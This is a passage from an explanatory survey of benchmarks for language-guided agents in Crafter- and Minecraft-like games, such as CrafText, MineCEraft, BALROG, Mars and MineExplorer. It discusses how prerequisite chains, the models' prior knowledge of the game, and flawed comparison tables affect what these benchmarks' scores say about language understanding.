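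In this design, words are linked to things mostly through a hand-programmed database search. This lets a researcher see where a failure happened. If the bot doesn't reach the house, the parser may have produced the wrong command, the memory may not have the label, or the bot may not have found a path. Two of the agents that Volovikova and colleagues trained for CrafText, PPO-T and the FiLM agent, go straight from text and image to action, so their failed episodes don't show which step went wrong.

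A parser that sees only the sentence can't use the world to settle an ambiguous request. Suppose a player types "build a tower by the house with a red roof". A person would check whether the house already has a red roof, but the parser has to decide from the sentence alone whether the roof belongs to the tower or the house.

### Five steps to place a stone

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, designed Crafter, the forerunner of CrafText's game, so that many materials require a tool that the player has to make first. Volovikova and colleagues use "place a stone" as an example of what this means for an instruction. The agent has to:

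1. Collect wood.
2. Use some of it to make a crafting table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table.
4. Mine a stone with the pickaxe.
5. Place the stone.

The instruction includes only the last step in the chain, and harder goals make the chain longer. A furnace requires stone, an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, plus a table and a furnace, and a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Meanwhile, the agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid monsters.

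If the agent tries to make something without the materials, nothing happens, and it gets no message about what is missing. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) keeps this rule in the larger game that CrafText uses, where a failed attempt just takes up a step. An agent that understands "place a stone" but has no stone therefore gets the same feedback as one that misreads the instruction and tries to place a furnace without the materials.

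Craftax has longer chains of prerequisites than Crafter. It has 65 achievements to Crafter's 22, and 19 kinds of creature to Crafter's three. Only magic or an enchanted sword can harm the fire creatures on one of its nine floors, and enchanting a sword requires a gemstone. One of the game's creators needed about five hours to complete every achievement in a single run, with unlimited time to think before each move.

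Long chains lower success rates even when each step is fairly easy. An agent that completes each of the five steps with 80% probability succeeds at "place a stone" 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, even if it understands the instruction perfectly.

The steps needed to get a stone belong to the rules of the game rather than to the meaning of "place a stone", because the instruction would mean the same in a game where stones lay loose on the ground. Volovikova and colleagues similarly list these hidden steps among CrafText's environmental challenges, not its linguistic ones.

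### What a failure shows

Volovikova and colleagues also reported CrafText success rates by object, but didn't name the agent that achieved them. The rate was 0.9 for tasks involving trees, 0.03 for water, 0.02 for iron, 0.01 for coal and 0.00 for plants.

| Shape | Material | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Line of two | Crafting tables | 0.78 |
| Line of two | Furnaces | 0.72 |
| Diagonal line of two | Stone | 0.67 |
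| Line of three | Crafting tables | 0.20 |
| Diagonal line of three | Crafting tables | 0.07 |
| Line of four | Stone | 0.81 |
| 2-by-2 square | Stone | 0.09 |
| 3-by-3 square | Stone | 0.004 |
| 2-by-2 square | Crafting tables or furnaces | 0.00 |

To see what these numbers can show about language, suppose an agent never succeeds by accident. Its success rate is then

S = u × e

where u is the share of episodes in which it understands the instruction, and e is the share of those in which it manages to carry it out. Neither share can exceed 1, so u must lie between S and 1. For iron, it could be anything from 0.02 to 1. An agent that can't find iron gets the same score whether it takes "iron" to mean iron, wood or nothing at all.

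An agent can easily succeed at the tasks involving trees by accident, because wood is the first material it needs for almost anything and it would collect wood even if it ignored its instructions. The 0.9 is therefore poor evidence about reading, although the formula seems to prove that the agent understood at least 90% of these tasks. The 0.02 is poor evidence for the opposite reason, since an agent can understand an instruction and still fail the task.

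Scores by object also mix different kinds of task. Drinking from a lake is one of the easier things to learn in Crafter, so the 0.03 for water probably comes from tasks such as placing something at a certain position relative to a lake. Plants may score so low because a sapling can take hundreds of steps to ripen.

Agents trained with PPO, the learning method behind CrafText's better agents, can at least learn to find coal. Matthews and colleagues used PPO to train an agent without instructions on Craftax-Classic, their fast version of Crafter, and it earned 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. An agent that never found coal would also miss both iron tools and the diamond, leaving at most 18 of the 22 achievements, or 82%. The PPO agent must therefore have found coal in many episodes. However, it played a smaller game and got the full reward for each new achievement, while CrafText's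 agents get a fiftieth of the game's usual reward. They may have had too little incentive to learn the way to coal, which would be a problem with training rather than with the word "coal".

The building tasks are harder to interpret. The instructions for two and three crafting tables can differ only in the number, yet the success rate falls from 0.78 to 0.20. The agent may be misreading the number, but a third table also takes more wood and has to go in the right place. Volovikova and colleagues conclude that the agent struggles with shapes larger than two blocks, but its success rate for a line of four stones is 0.81. Stone is plentiful once the agent has a pickaxe, so materials may matter more than length. But a 2-by-2 square also takes four stones, and its success rate is only 0.09. Either arranging blocks in a square is much harder, or the agent doesn't know the word "square", or one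 of the figures is wrong.

Testing an agent that receives the goal as a code, as suggested above for moving creatures, would help to separate these explanations. Researchers can also learn from failed episodes. They could give an agent the same world twice, once with the instruction to mine iron and once with the instruction to grow a plant. If it makes a stone pickaxe and heads for the mountains the first time and looks for saplings in the grass the second time, it has understood much of both instructions, even if it dies before completing either.

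### Ways to shorten the chain

One remedy is to supply the prerequisites, as Park and colleagues did for their Crafter agent. MineDojo has such tasks at several levels of difficulty. An agent asked to harvest wool might start with shears and a sheep nearby, or it might have to make the shears and find a sheep.

The easy version of a task, which starts the agent with what it needs, removes the chain of prerequisites but also reveals much of the goal. An agent holding shears in front of a sheep hardly needs an instruction. A designer could avoid this by supplying the means for several goals at once. MineDojo's tasks include shearing a sheep, hunting a sheep, milking a cow and hunting a cow. If the agent always started with shears, a bucket and a sword beside both animals, it would need the text to know which of the four to do. The test would still not measure whether the agent can work out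 from a short request what it has to do first.

Another remedy is to give credit for each step. In the five-step chain, an agent that always makes a wooden pickaxe and then stops would get 60% for "place a stone" without reading the instruction, because many goals begin with the same steps. ALFRED's partial credit has the same weakness. Credit would better measure language understanding if it started where the instructions diverge, for example when the agent at the crafting table has to choose between a sword and a pickaxe.

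Credit for easy steps can also discourage agents from attempting hard ones. When Matthews and colleagues gave one point for every achievement in Craftax, agents learned to stay out of the dungeons, where they usually died quickly. The researchers then made the harder achievements worth three, five or eight points.

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses programs to guide the agent through a chain of prerequisites. A language model reads the game's source code and writes a small program for each skill. The program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, each paired with another skill to use if the condition isn't met. For a stone pickaxe, the conditions are having wood, having stone and standing near a table.

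Suppose the target is a stone pickaxe, and the agent has some wood but no stone and no wooden pickaxe. The program finds that stone is missing and turns to the skill for mining it. That skill requires a wooden pickaxe, so the program turns to the skill for making one. It continues until it reaches a skill the agent can perform immediately. The program gives the agent only the name of that skill and a reward for completing it, and checks again after every game step.

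On Craftax-Classic, agents trained this way reached six times the median performance of earlier methods, and they were the only ones in the comparison that made iron tools and mined diamonds. In AI2-THOR, the simulator underlying ALFRED, their median success rate was 66.7%, while two earlier methods scored 0%. These results suggest that agents can learn the individual steps and that much of the difficulty is in combining them.

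This set-up would be a weak test of language, however. The agent can mine a diamond without having learned that diamonds require an iron pickaxe, because the program already contains that rule. The agent only has to tell apart a limited number of skill names, about 90 in the largest experiment. When Bornemann and colleagues tested it on goals that people had defined, a separate text-matching step chose the skill whose name was closest to the goal's.

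### MineCEraft, where gathering is no obstacle

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on building in Minecraft without making them gather materials. The benchmark has 723 instructions in 17 categories, including walls, roofs, bridges, domes and houses for wheelchair users. A civil engineering academic designed the task types, and the team varied the sizes, materials and wording. The models receive text but no images, and they write code using a library of ready-made commands. A game command places each block instantly.

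An instruction such as "Build an arch bridge" has many correct answers, so programs check the structure's materials, shape and size, whether every block connects to the ground, and whether the agent built supports before the parts that rest on them. An episode succeeds only if the structure passes every check that applies. A separate score measures stability by dividing the peak stress in a good reference design by the peak stress in the agent's structure. For a flat roof on five columns, the evenly spaced reference design had a peak stress of about 60 megapascals. A model that put two of the columns side by side reached about 140 megapascals, which gives a score of 43%.

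| | All checks passed | Material | Shape | Size | Every block connects to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 92.7% | 53.4% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 70.4% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 84.5% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.4% | 27.0% | 22.2% | 3.2% | 77.8% |
| Two engineers, on 25 of the tasks | about 90% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 91.7% | 98.3% |

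These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The human result comes from only two people, both construction engineers who had played Minecraft before.

The stronger models got the material right much more often than the shape. To use the right material, a model mostly has to copy a word such as "oak" into a command, but to build an arch it has to work out the coordinates of every block. GPT-5 mini scored 92.7% on materials, so it followed at least that part of most instructions, and many of its failures probably come from geometry.

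Models sometimes had the ability to meet a checker's requirement but didn't use it until prompted. The benchmark also scores how directly the builder moves from one block to the next. A loop that lays a 10-by-10 floor and returns to the same edge after each row travels 180 blocks, while a zigzag route travels 99, so the loop scores 55%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged about 56%. On a foundation-building task, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt didn't improve efficiency, but telling the models to think about the order of the blocks raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 58% to 100% and the other two models' scores to 79%.

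Results also varied with the wording of the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the right material in 100% of tasks that began with "construct", 50% with "build" and 25% with "create". These scores are all multiples of 25, so each probably rests on only a few tasks, and the differences may be due to chance. Technical vocabulary caused no obvious trouble, since the abbreviation SOMD worked about as well as "slab on metal deck".

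In the clearest misreading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro built houses with five beds when asked for a "five-bed house". The human engineer built five bedrooms, which is what the phrase usually means.

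## Agents that already know the game

The trained agents in BabyAI, RTFM and Messenger start with no knowledge of their games. A large language model already knows a lot about Minecraft, because its training text includes wikis, guides and forum answers about the game. Asked to make a stone pickaxe in a Minecraft-like world, it can produce the steps from memory and ignore any manual or hint provided. Designers of the early benchmarks didn't have to account for this.

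A model that knows every Minecraft recipe still has to read the instruction to learn whether to make a stone pickaxe or a furnace. But it may not need to read a manual, because it may already know the facts the manual describes. RTFM avoids this problem by shuffling its rules for every game, while any benchmark that keeps Minecraft's real rules is vulnerable to it.

Prior knowledge also makes the text-blind baseline less informative. An agent trained from scratch loses the manual's information when researchers remove the manual, but a language model already knows most of it. If the model succeeds in 70% of episodes both with and without the manual, it may have ignored the manual, or it may have read it and learned nothing new.

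### BabyAI is nearly solved, Crafter isn't

*BALROG* (2024) tests language models on six existing games, including BabyAI and Crafter, the survival game that CrafText's world derives from. The models receive the games as text. A line in BabyAI might read "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward", according to a description of the scoring, also titled *BALROG*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A BabyAI episode scores 100 or 0, and a Crafter episode scores the percentage of the game's 22 achievements that the model unlocks.

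GPT-4o did best in 2024. It averaged 77.6% on BabyAI over 25 episodes of each of five tasks, according to BALROG's documentation. On Crafter it reached 33%, or about seven achievements, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Nearly all the models did worse on BabyAI when given a picture as well as the text.

By August 2026, most of BALROG's BabyAI tasks had become too easy to tell agents apart. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini as a ReAct agent, a standard set-up in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action. The agent was already at the ceiling on four of the five tasks. It succeeded about 67% of the time on the fifth, which requires picking up one object and going to another in the right order. If the other four scores are close to 100%, the average is about 93%. GPT-6.1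 Sol, one of the strongest models, scored 99% and 100% on two BabyAI tests.

Huang and colleagues then let a second copy of the model read records of earlier episodes and write programs that the agent could call. After 200 practice episodes, the agent was nearly perfect on the remaining task and wrote about an eighth as much text. One of the programs interprets the instruction. While testing drafts of it on old instructions, the model found that "go to X after you pick up Y" means picking up Y first. When it couldn't run code, it missed this rule, which affected 6.7% of episodes. Baby Language is regular enough for a short program to interpret, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that an agent could handle freer English.

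BabyAI involves little game knowledge that a model could recall, beyond the fact that keys open doors. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the model has to plan at a low level because it can't give a command like "go to kitchen". But the model already knows English, and BabyAI's text version names objects in the same words as the instruction, much as RTFM's board shares its words with the manual.

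Scores on Crafter have changed much less. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini up to 2,000 actions per episode, and no method they tried reached 30% of the achievements, even after 200 practice episodes. This may not be a decline from GPT-4o's 33%, because the two studies described the game differently and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. The strongest models were too expensive for the researchers to test and may well do better.

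GPT-5.4-mini's training data surely includes many explanations of how to make an iron pickaxe. In Crafter, the model also has to find coal on a partly visible map, find food, and survive zombies, and memorized guides are not enough for that. Agents trained in the game itself do better, such as the PPO agent that earned 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic. Recall helps more in games where one command does the crafting.

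*Agentick* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, criticises BALROG for not breaking scores down by ability. A Crafter score of 30% doesn't show whether the model lacked a recipe, got lost or starved.

CrafText tested three language models of 24 to 32 billion parameters without further training. The results date from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Volovikova and colleagues gave the models the instruction and a text description of the surroundings. Single goals were tasks like "Make a crafting table", and combined goals added another task, such as crafting a stone sword.

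| Agent | Single goals | Combined goals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Qwen | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| PPO-T, trained in the game | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| PPO-T+, trained in the game | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| FiLM, trained in the game | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The researchers took the 0.21 result as a sign that the models had some grasp of the game's mechanics. Nobody had trained the models in the game, so that grasp must have come from what they had read about similar games, from the prompt, or from both. The models would have needed it to follow an instruction like "make a crafting table", which doesn't mention wood.

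### What a changed recipe tests

In Crafter, as in Minecraft, a crafting table requires wood. Suppose a designer changes Crafter so that mining stone yields diamonds and a crafting table requires two diamonds. The agent receives the instruction "place a table" and a sheet of rules. The accompanying table compares an agent that relies on its memory of the game with one that follows the sheet.

| Rule on the sheet | Rule in the game | Agent that relies on memory | Agent that follows the sheet |
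|---|---|---|---|
| A table takes wood | A table takes wood | Chops a tree and succeeds | Chops a tree and succeeds |
| Stone yields diamonds, and a table takes two | The same | Chops trees and fails | Mines two stones and succeeds |
| A table takes two diamonds | A table takes wood | Chops a tree and succeeds | Hunts for diamonds and fails |

When the sheet agrees with common knowledge, an agent that reads it and an agent that relies on prior knowledge behave identically, so success is not evidence of reading. Their behavior differs when the sheet is true but surprising.

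In the last row, GPT-3's guidance for bringing a pig into the Nether in MineDojo ended with a wrong step, and an agent that knew the game would have done better by ignoring that step. Departing from the text is not always a failure of understanding, so a test of this kind is fair only if the designer has made sure the text is true.

The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how often an agent uses the text. Suppose the agent follows the sheet in a fraction r of episodes and its memory in the rest, and carries out a correct plan with probability e. It then succeeds with probability e when the sheet and its memory agree, and r × e when they conflict. If it succeeds in 60% of ordinary games and 45% of altered ones, r = 45/60 = 75%. This assumes that the altered game is no harder to play.

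### Mars, a Crafter with different rules

The diamond table comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, who built a version of Crafter that contradicts common sense. The changes are of three kinds:

- Terrain: trees may grow near sand, and lava may be harmless.
- Survival: cows may attack the player.
- Recipes and resources: stone may yield coal, and a table may require any material.

A program checks that each altered world is playable. It searches backwards from every achievement to rule out deadlocks, such as a wooden pickaxe that requires wood to make when wood can only be cut with a wooden pickaxe. It also checks that the world has enough of each material. The agent must be able to both gain and lose quantities such as health, so if cows cause harm, something else has to restore health.

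In most of the tests, the agent had to work out the new rules by playing, so the tests measured how well it could notice that its knowledge was wrong. The table gives scores for two agents that used GPT-4 and for DreamerV3, which starts with no prior knowledge but trained for a million steps in each world. The reflecting agent stops after each sub-goal to write down the rules it has inferred.

| What changed | GPT-4, ReAct | GPT-4, reflecting | DreamerV3 |
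|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Terrain | 7.6% | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Recipes | 4.6% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Terrain and recipes | 3.8% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Survival and recipes | 1.3% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| All three | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

All the figures look low partly because Crafter's score averages the logarithms of the 22 success rates. An agent that always unlocked half the achievements and never unlocked the other half would score about 9%.

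Changing only the terrain or only the survival rules made little difference to GPT-4, while changing the recipes cut the ReAct agent's score nearly in half. With both new survival rules and new recipes, ReAct fell from 8.0% to 1.3%, but DreamerV3 scored slightly higher than in the ordinary game, so this world can't be much harder for a player without expectations. GPT-4's fall more likely reflects how much of its ordinary score came from prior knowledge. With all three kinds of change, DreamerV3 also did badly, so some of the difficulty there lies in the world itself.

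Tang and colleagues also gave the ReAct agent the rules in writing.

| World | Without written rules | With written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| New survival rules and recipes | 1.3% | 9.2% |

The written rules added 3.6 points when they largely agreed with what GPT-4 knew and 7.9 points when they didn't. The larger gain is good evidence that the model used the text, since it could not have recalled those rules. The researchers stress the remaining gap between 11.6% and 9.2%, which they attribute to the difficulty of applying rules that contradict common sense. That gap is small for an experiment with so few episodes, but the gap in average reward is larger, at 7.9 against 4.9, with each achievement worth one point.

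Without written rules, the reflecting agent found only about 28% of the true rules. Another version, which stored successful plans for reuse, dropped from 8.3% to 1.5% when the recipes changed. In the changed world, it collected diamonds more often than in ordinary Crafter because it could mine them by hand, but it rarely managed to use two of them to make a table.

These results come from a January 2024 GPT-4 model, which is far weaker than today's models. Later agents have used explicit rules to play Mars. In *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), for example, a learned world model checks whether each action fits the game's mechanics before the agent takes it.

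The evaluation uses seven fixed altered worlds, which will no longer protect against recall once descriptions of them enter a model's training text. The program behind Mars can generate many more, so researchers could use a new one for every test, as RTFM does with its manuals.

### Inventing recipes in TextCraft

TextCraft, a text-only game about crafting Minecraft items, is a good place to test invented recipes because the agent doesn't have to navigate or fight. If an invented recipe combines two of 20 ingredients, there are 190 possible pairs, so an agent that doesn't read the recipe has about a 0.5% chance of guessing it on the first try. The designer would also have to limit attempts, since otherwise the agent could try all 190 pairs.

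Lai and colleagues tested models on 150 TextCraft tasks that differ systematically from the practice tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each succeeded in 100% of tasks of the familiar kind, but in only 82%, 62% and 55% of the others, respectively. These drops don't show that the models were relying on recall, because unfamiliar tasks can also take more steps. Testing for recall would require comparing the same tasks with real recipes and with swapped ingredients, so that the number of steps stayed the same.

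One of the comparisons shows that stored advice can do harm. StartLux-27B, a model that picks actions without lengthy reasoning, succeeded in 63% of the unfamiliar tasks by itself, but in only 1.3% when another system gave it advice that a language model had prepared before the test and could not revise. Its success rate on the familiar tasks also fell, from 100% to 53%, so the advice was probably poor as well as out of date.

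### MineExplorer removes the special knowledge

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MineExplorer*, argue that Minecraft benchmarks depend too much on knowledge that applies only to Minecraft. They discarded tasks that require such knowledge instead of changing the game's rules. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a reference sheet on those rules and had it judge whether each of 3,382 short tasks from an earlier benchmark required facts that go against ordinary expectations, such as an odd crafting recipe. Only 1,497 tasks remained, so by this standard more than half of the original tasks required special knowledge.

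The researchers then had a team of AI agents join up to four of these tasks into a chain, build a scene for it in Minecraft and write programs to check each step. The instruction leaves out some steps, so the model being tested might have to realise, for example, that it needs a tool before it can mine a certain block. People reviewed the 1,039 results and kept 813. The models see the game as images and have three minutes of game time.

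| Model | 1 task | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

If each task in a chain were an independent attempt with a 77.7% chance of success, Claude would complete 60% of the two-task chains and 36% of the four-task ones. It did much worse, so something besides the added chances to fail must make the chains difficult. Two likely reasons are hidden steps and the wider area the agent has to search, since failed navigation was the most common error. When Claude succeeded, it took an average of 73 of the 1,800 available steps, which suggests that it mostly completed tasks whose solution was nearby.

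Claude Opus 4.6 chose the tasks, helped build the scenes and got the highest score. Human reviewers also judged whether each scene was valid by watching Claude play it. Ju and colleagues argue that the rule-based checks and human review limit any bias. They may be right, but Claude's lead over the other models is less certain than the drop in score from one task to four, which every model showed.

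MineExplorer makes the comparison fairer to models trained on little text about Minecraft. It doesn't test whether an agent would follow a text that contradicts its expectations, because ordinary expectations hold in the remaining tasks.

Another way to keep agents from relying on recall is to test them on facts that no guide could contain. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected requests from experienced players who were playing Minecraft alongside an agent. In one example, a player tells the agent to remember a place as "weapon_storage" and later asks it to fetch a pickaxe. The agent has to use what the player told it, because the place exists only in that world. The benchmark also forbids shortcuts such as teleporting or reading the whole map. GPT-4o failed 71 of 216 steps, with errors in coding, handling items, navigating and understanding what players were referring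 to.

### Is prior knowledge part of understanding?

People use prior knowledge to understand requests. Someone who hears "clean a red cloth" looks for a sink, though the speaker didn't mention one. Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to know, so an agent without that knowledge would need a manual with every instruction. Messenger's EMMA could handle new synonyms only because it included a language model pretrained on ordinary text. On this view, penalising an agent for knowing that tables are made of wood means penalising it for knowing what "table" means.

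An agent that correctly fills in missing steps from memory has understood the request, which is a good argument against treating recall as cheating. But if memory alone could produce the success, it isn't evidence that the agent would have noticed a change in the text.

Test designers also accept that some knowledge comes with the meaning of words. Tang and colleagues did not change the raw materials of tools, reasoning that an item's name often reflects what it is made of. A wooden pickaxe made of iron would contradict its name, whereas a table made of diamonds would only be unusual. Ju and colleagues kept tasks that need general knowledge of the world and dropped those that need knowledge specific to Minecraft. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since anyone who knows the word "pickaxe" can guess that it breaks stone, but knowing that a wooden one won't break iron ore requires knowledge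 of the game.

Altered rules may test whether a model can override habit as well as whether it understands the text. Tang and colleagues compare their task to that of an American driver in Britain, who soon adapts to driving on the left. Such a driver understands the rule from the first day but may still drift to the right when tired. A model could likewise understand that a table takes two diamonds and still head for a tree to get wood 200 steps later. Researchers could distinguish this from a failure of comprehension by asking the model for the recipe when it goes wrong. If it answers correctly, it has read the text but failed to act on it.

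### ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games without text

ARC-AGI-3 removes both the familiar rules and the text. According to *Agentick*, it consists of 135 turn-based grid games. They come with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve all the games and that the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, the strongest models scored well over half on the standard set-up.

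Current models can work out many unfamiliar rules by trial and error, which GPT-4 did badly in Mars, so its failures there are a poor guide to how today's models would do in altered worlds. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can learn the rules from a manual, because it doesn't provide one.

Having the complete rules doesn't guarantee good play either. Epoch AI gave models the rulebook, card list and map of the board game Earthborne Rangers and had them play it up to 30 times while taking notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21 and showed very little sign of improving. These models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, and Earthborne Rangers is a much longer game, so the two results don't conflict. Researchers could measure what a manual contributes by having the same model play games as unfamiliar as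 those in ARC-AGI-3, some with a written explanation and others without.

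## How the benchmarks compare, feature by feature

Two published tables compare benchmarks of this kind. Zhong and colleagues' table, published with SILG, which puts five environments behind a common interface, gives numbers, while the table Volovikova and colleagues published with CrafText uses ticks and crosses. The numbers are more useful, although they also need some care.

### SILG's numbers

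SILG's table covers RTFM, Messenger, NetHack, ALFWorld and Touchdown. In Touchdown, the agent follows written directions through Google Street View images of a city. SILG replaces those images with grids of labels for what each part of the image shows.

| | RTFM | Messenger | NetHack | ALFWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions available | 5 | 5 | 23 | More than 50 | 1 to 5 |
| Average length of text | 31 words | 30 words | 9 words | 100 words | 90 words |
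| Different words | 262 | 595 | About 100 | 1,237 | 4,999 |
| References to follow | 6 | 3 | 1 | About 4 | About 7 |
| What is new in the test | Rules | Rules | Maps | Instructions, rooms | Instructions |
| Expert's win rate | 100% | 100% | 78.1% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Expert's average steps | 6.0 | 2.2 | 34.4 | 7.8 to 9.6 | 33.6 |
| Frames per second | 240 | 1,627 | 439 | 7 | 779 |

Which game appears hardest depends on the row. RTFM requires twice as many references as Messenger, so it should be harder, but experts win both games every time. SILG's basic agent did well on RTFM's easiest stage and failed completely on Messenger's.

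Some of the numbers also depend on who counted. In SILG, a reference is a link from one part of the text to another that the agent must follow to know what to do. SILG counts six for RTFM, while the RTFM paper mentions five "hops" of reasoning in its introduction and later lists seven steps. For Touchdown, Zhong and colleagues added the number of sentences and the number of connecting words such as "then". By that method, "go straight, then turn left, then stop" has three references, though no part of it refers to another.

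SILG gives Messenger's vocabulary as 595 words, while Hanjie and colleagues give 1,125, although the two papers share three authors. SILG may have counted only the text of the first stage. Its other figures also seem to describe the easiest versions of the games. It reports that an expert finishes Messenger in 2.2 steps, and the entities are two squares from the agent only in the first stage.

Frame rate limits which experiments are practical, because agents that learn from rewards need a huge number of steps. The first stage of training txt2π on RTFM took 100 million frames. A single copy of ALFWorld, running at seven frames per second, would take more than five months to produce as many.

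### CrafText's ticks and crosses

Volovikova and colleagues compare 11 environments on nine yes-or-no questions. The environments are the seven benchmarks discussed throughout, plus HomeGrid, Touchdown, IGLU (in which agents build structures from blocks) and Cereal Bar (in which a leader tells a follower which cards to collect). An asterisk marks an entry that conflicts with the benchmark's own paper, another source's description of the benchmark or the text of the CrafText paper.

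| | Over 3,000 words | Text over 50 words long | Diverse abilities | Chance | Dynamic world | Over 50 objects | Runs on GPUs | Generated world | Two kinds of held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| BabyAI | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓\* | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| RTFM | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗\* | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Messenger | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
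| Touchdown | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓\* | ✗ |
| ALFRED | ✓ | ✗\* | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Cereal Bar | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| IGLU | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓\* | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| MineDojo | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| CraftAssist | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓\* | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| CrafText | ✓\* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table's row for RTFM doesn't match any version of the game. The cross for chance is wrong when the monsters move, because they choose their steps partly at random. In the simplest variant the monsters stand still, so the cross is right but the tick for a dynamic world is wrong.

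Volovikova and colleagues give BabyAI a tick for a dynamic world, but it fails their own definition of a dynamic environment because Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe objects that the agent picks up, drops and moves, and nothing that moves by itself. Volovikova and colleagues also write that BabyAI and similar environments "allow state changes", which is a looser standard. ALFRED meets that standard too, because its agents slice potatoes and heat eggs, but it has a cross for a dynamic world.

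One paper's comparison table marks CraftAssist and IGLU as stochastic, but its text calls both deterministic. The text also claims that changes in the environment can't influence the agent's decisions in either benchmark. That is wrong for CraftAssist, which the table correctly marks as dynamic. Gray and colleagues put their bot in a world with animals and other players that can change things while it works. They don't state whether the same action can have different results.

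CrafText's own tick for vocabulary is uncertain, because the cut-off is 3,000 different words and the paper gives 3,423 in its abstract but 2,923 in its description of the dataset. The preprint has the same two word counts, but it gives 496 goals where the published version gives 476. The published breakdown by type of task adds up to 476, so that figure is probably right. However, the breakdown lists 28 finished goals for building squares when only 25 are possible.

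ALFRED has a cross for text length, but Shridhar and colleagues give directions nearly 100 words long. The cross makes sense only if the one-sentence goal counts as the instruction and the directions don't. By that rule, RTFM should also have a cross, since its instruction is as short as "Defeat the Order of the Forest" and only its manual exceeds 50 words.

Touchdown's tick for a generated world is the strangest entry, because its world consists of photographs of real streets. ALFRED's tick is easier to defend because, although its 120 rooms are fixed, a program randomizes the objects' positions and the agent's starting position.

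Other entries are debatable. Volovikova and colleagues don't define "diverse abilities", and they give a tick only to MineDojo and CrafText. BabyAI seems to deserve one at least as much, because each of its 19 levels requires a stated subset of 13 skills. Messenger's cross in the last column is fair on a strict reading. Its test games have both new sentences and new roles, but its main score doesn't separate the two, and the agent's goal never changes. CrafText reports separate scores for new wordings and new goals.

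The table's link to RTFM's code also goes to a different organisation's repository than the link in the RTFM paper, so the paper's link is a better starting point for anyone who wants to run the game.

### What the cut-offs hide

Three of the nine columns depend on a cut-off, and small changes to the cut-offs or the counting method would change the result.

The vocabulary cut-off of 3,000 words would give CrafText (2,923 words) and Messenger (1,125) the same cross as BabyAI (31), although Messenger's vocabulary is 36 times the size of BabyAI's. A cut-off of 1,000 would give CrafText and Messenger ticks.

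The 50-word cut-off for text length treats BabyAI and RTFM differently for no clear reason. BabyAI's Baby Language allows instructions of up to 72 words, longer than the manual in RTFM's fire goblin game. Messenger's manuals average between 30 and 60 words depending on the stage, so whether Messenger passes depends on the stage and on whether the cut-off applies to the average or the longest manual.

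The result for objects depends on how they are counted. ALFRED passes with 58 types. RTFM fails if all goblins count as one object, but each of its monsters has one of four elements and each weapon has one of eight modifiers. The appendix to the RTFM paper lists nine monsters and eight weapons, so counting a fire goblin and a cold goblin separately gives 36 monsters and 64 weapons, or 100 objects. The list is also incomplete, since the paper's first example includes a jackal, a spider, a warg, a lynx and a hammer that are not on it.

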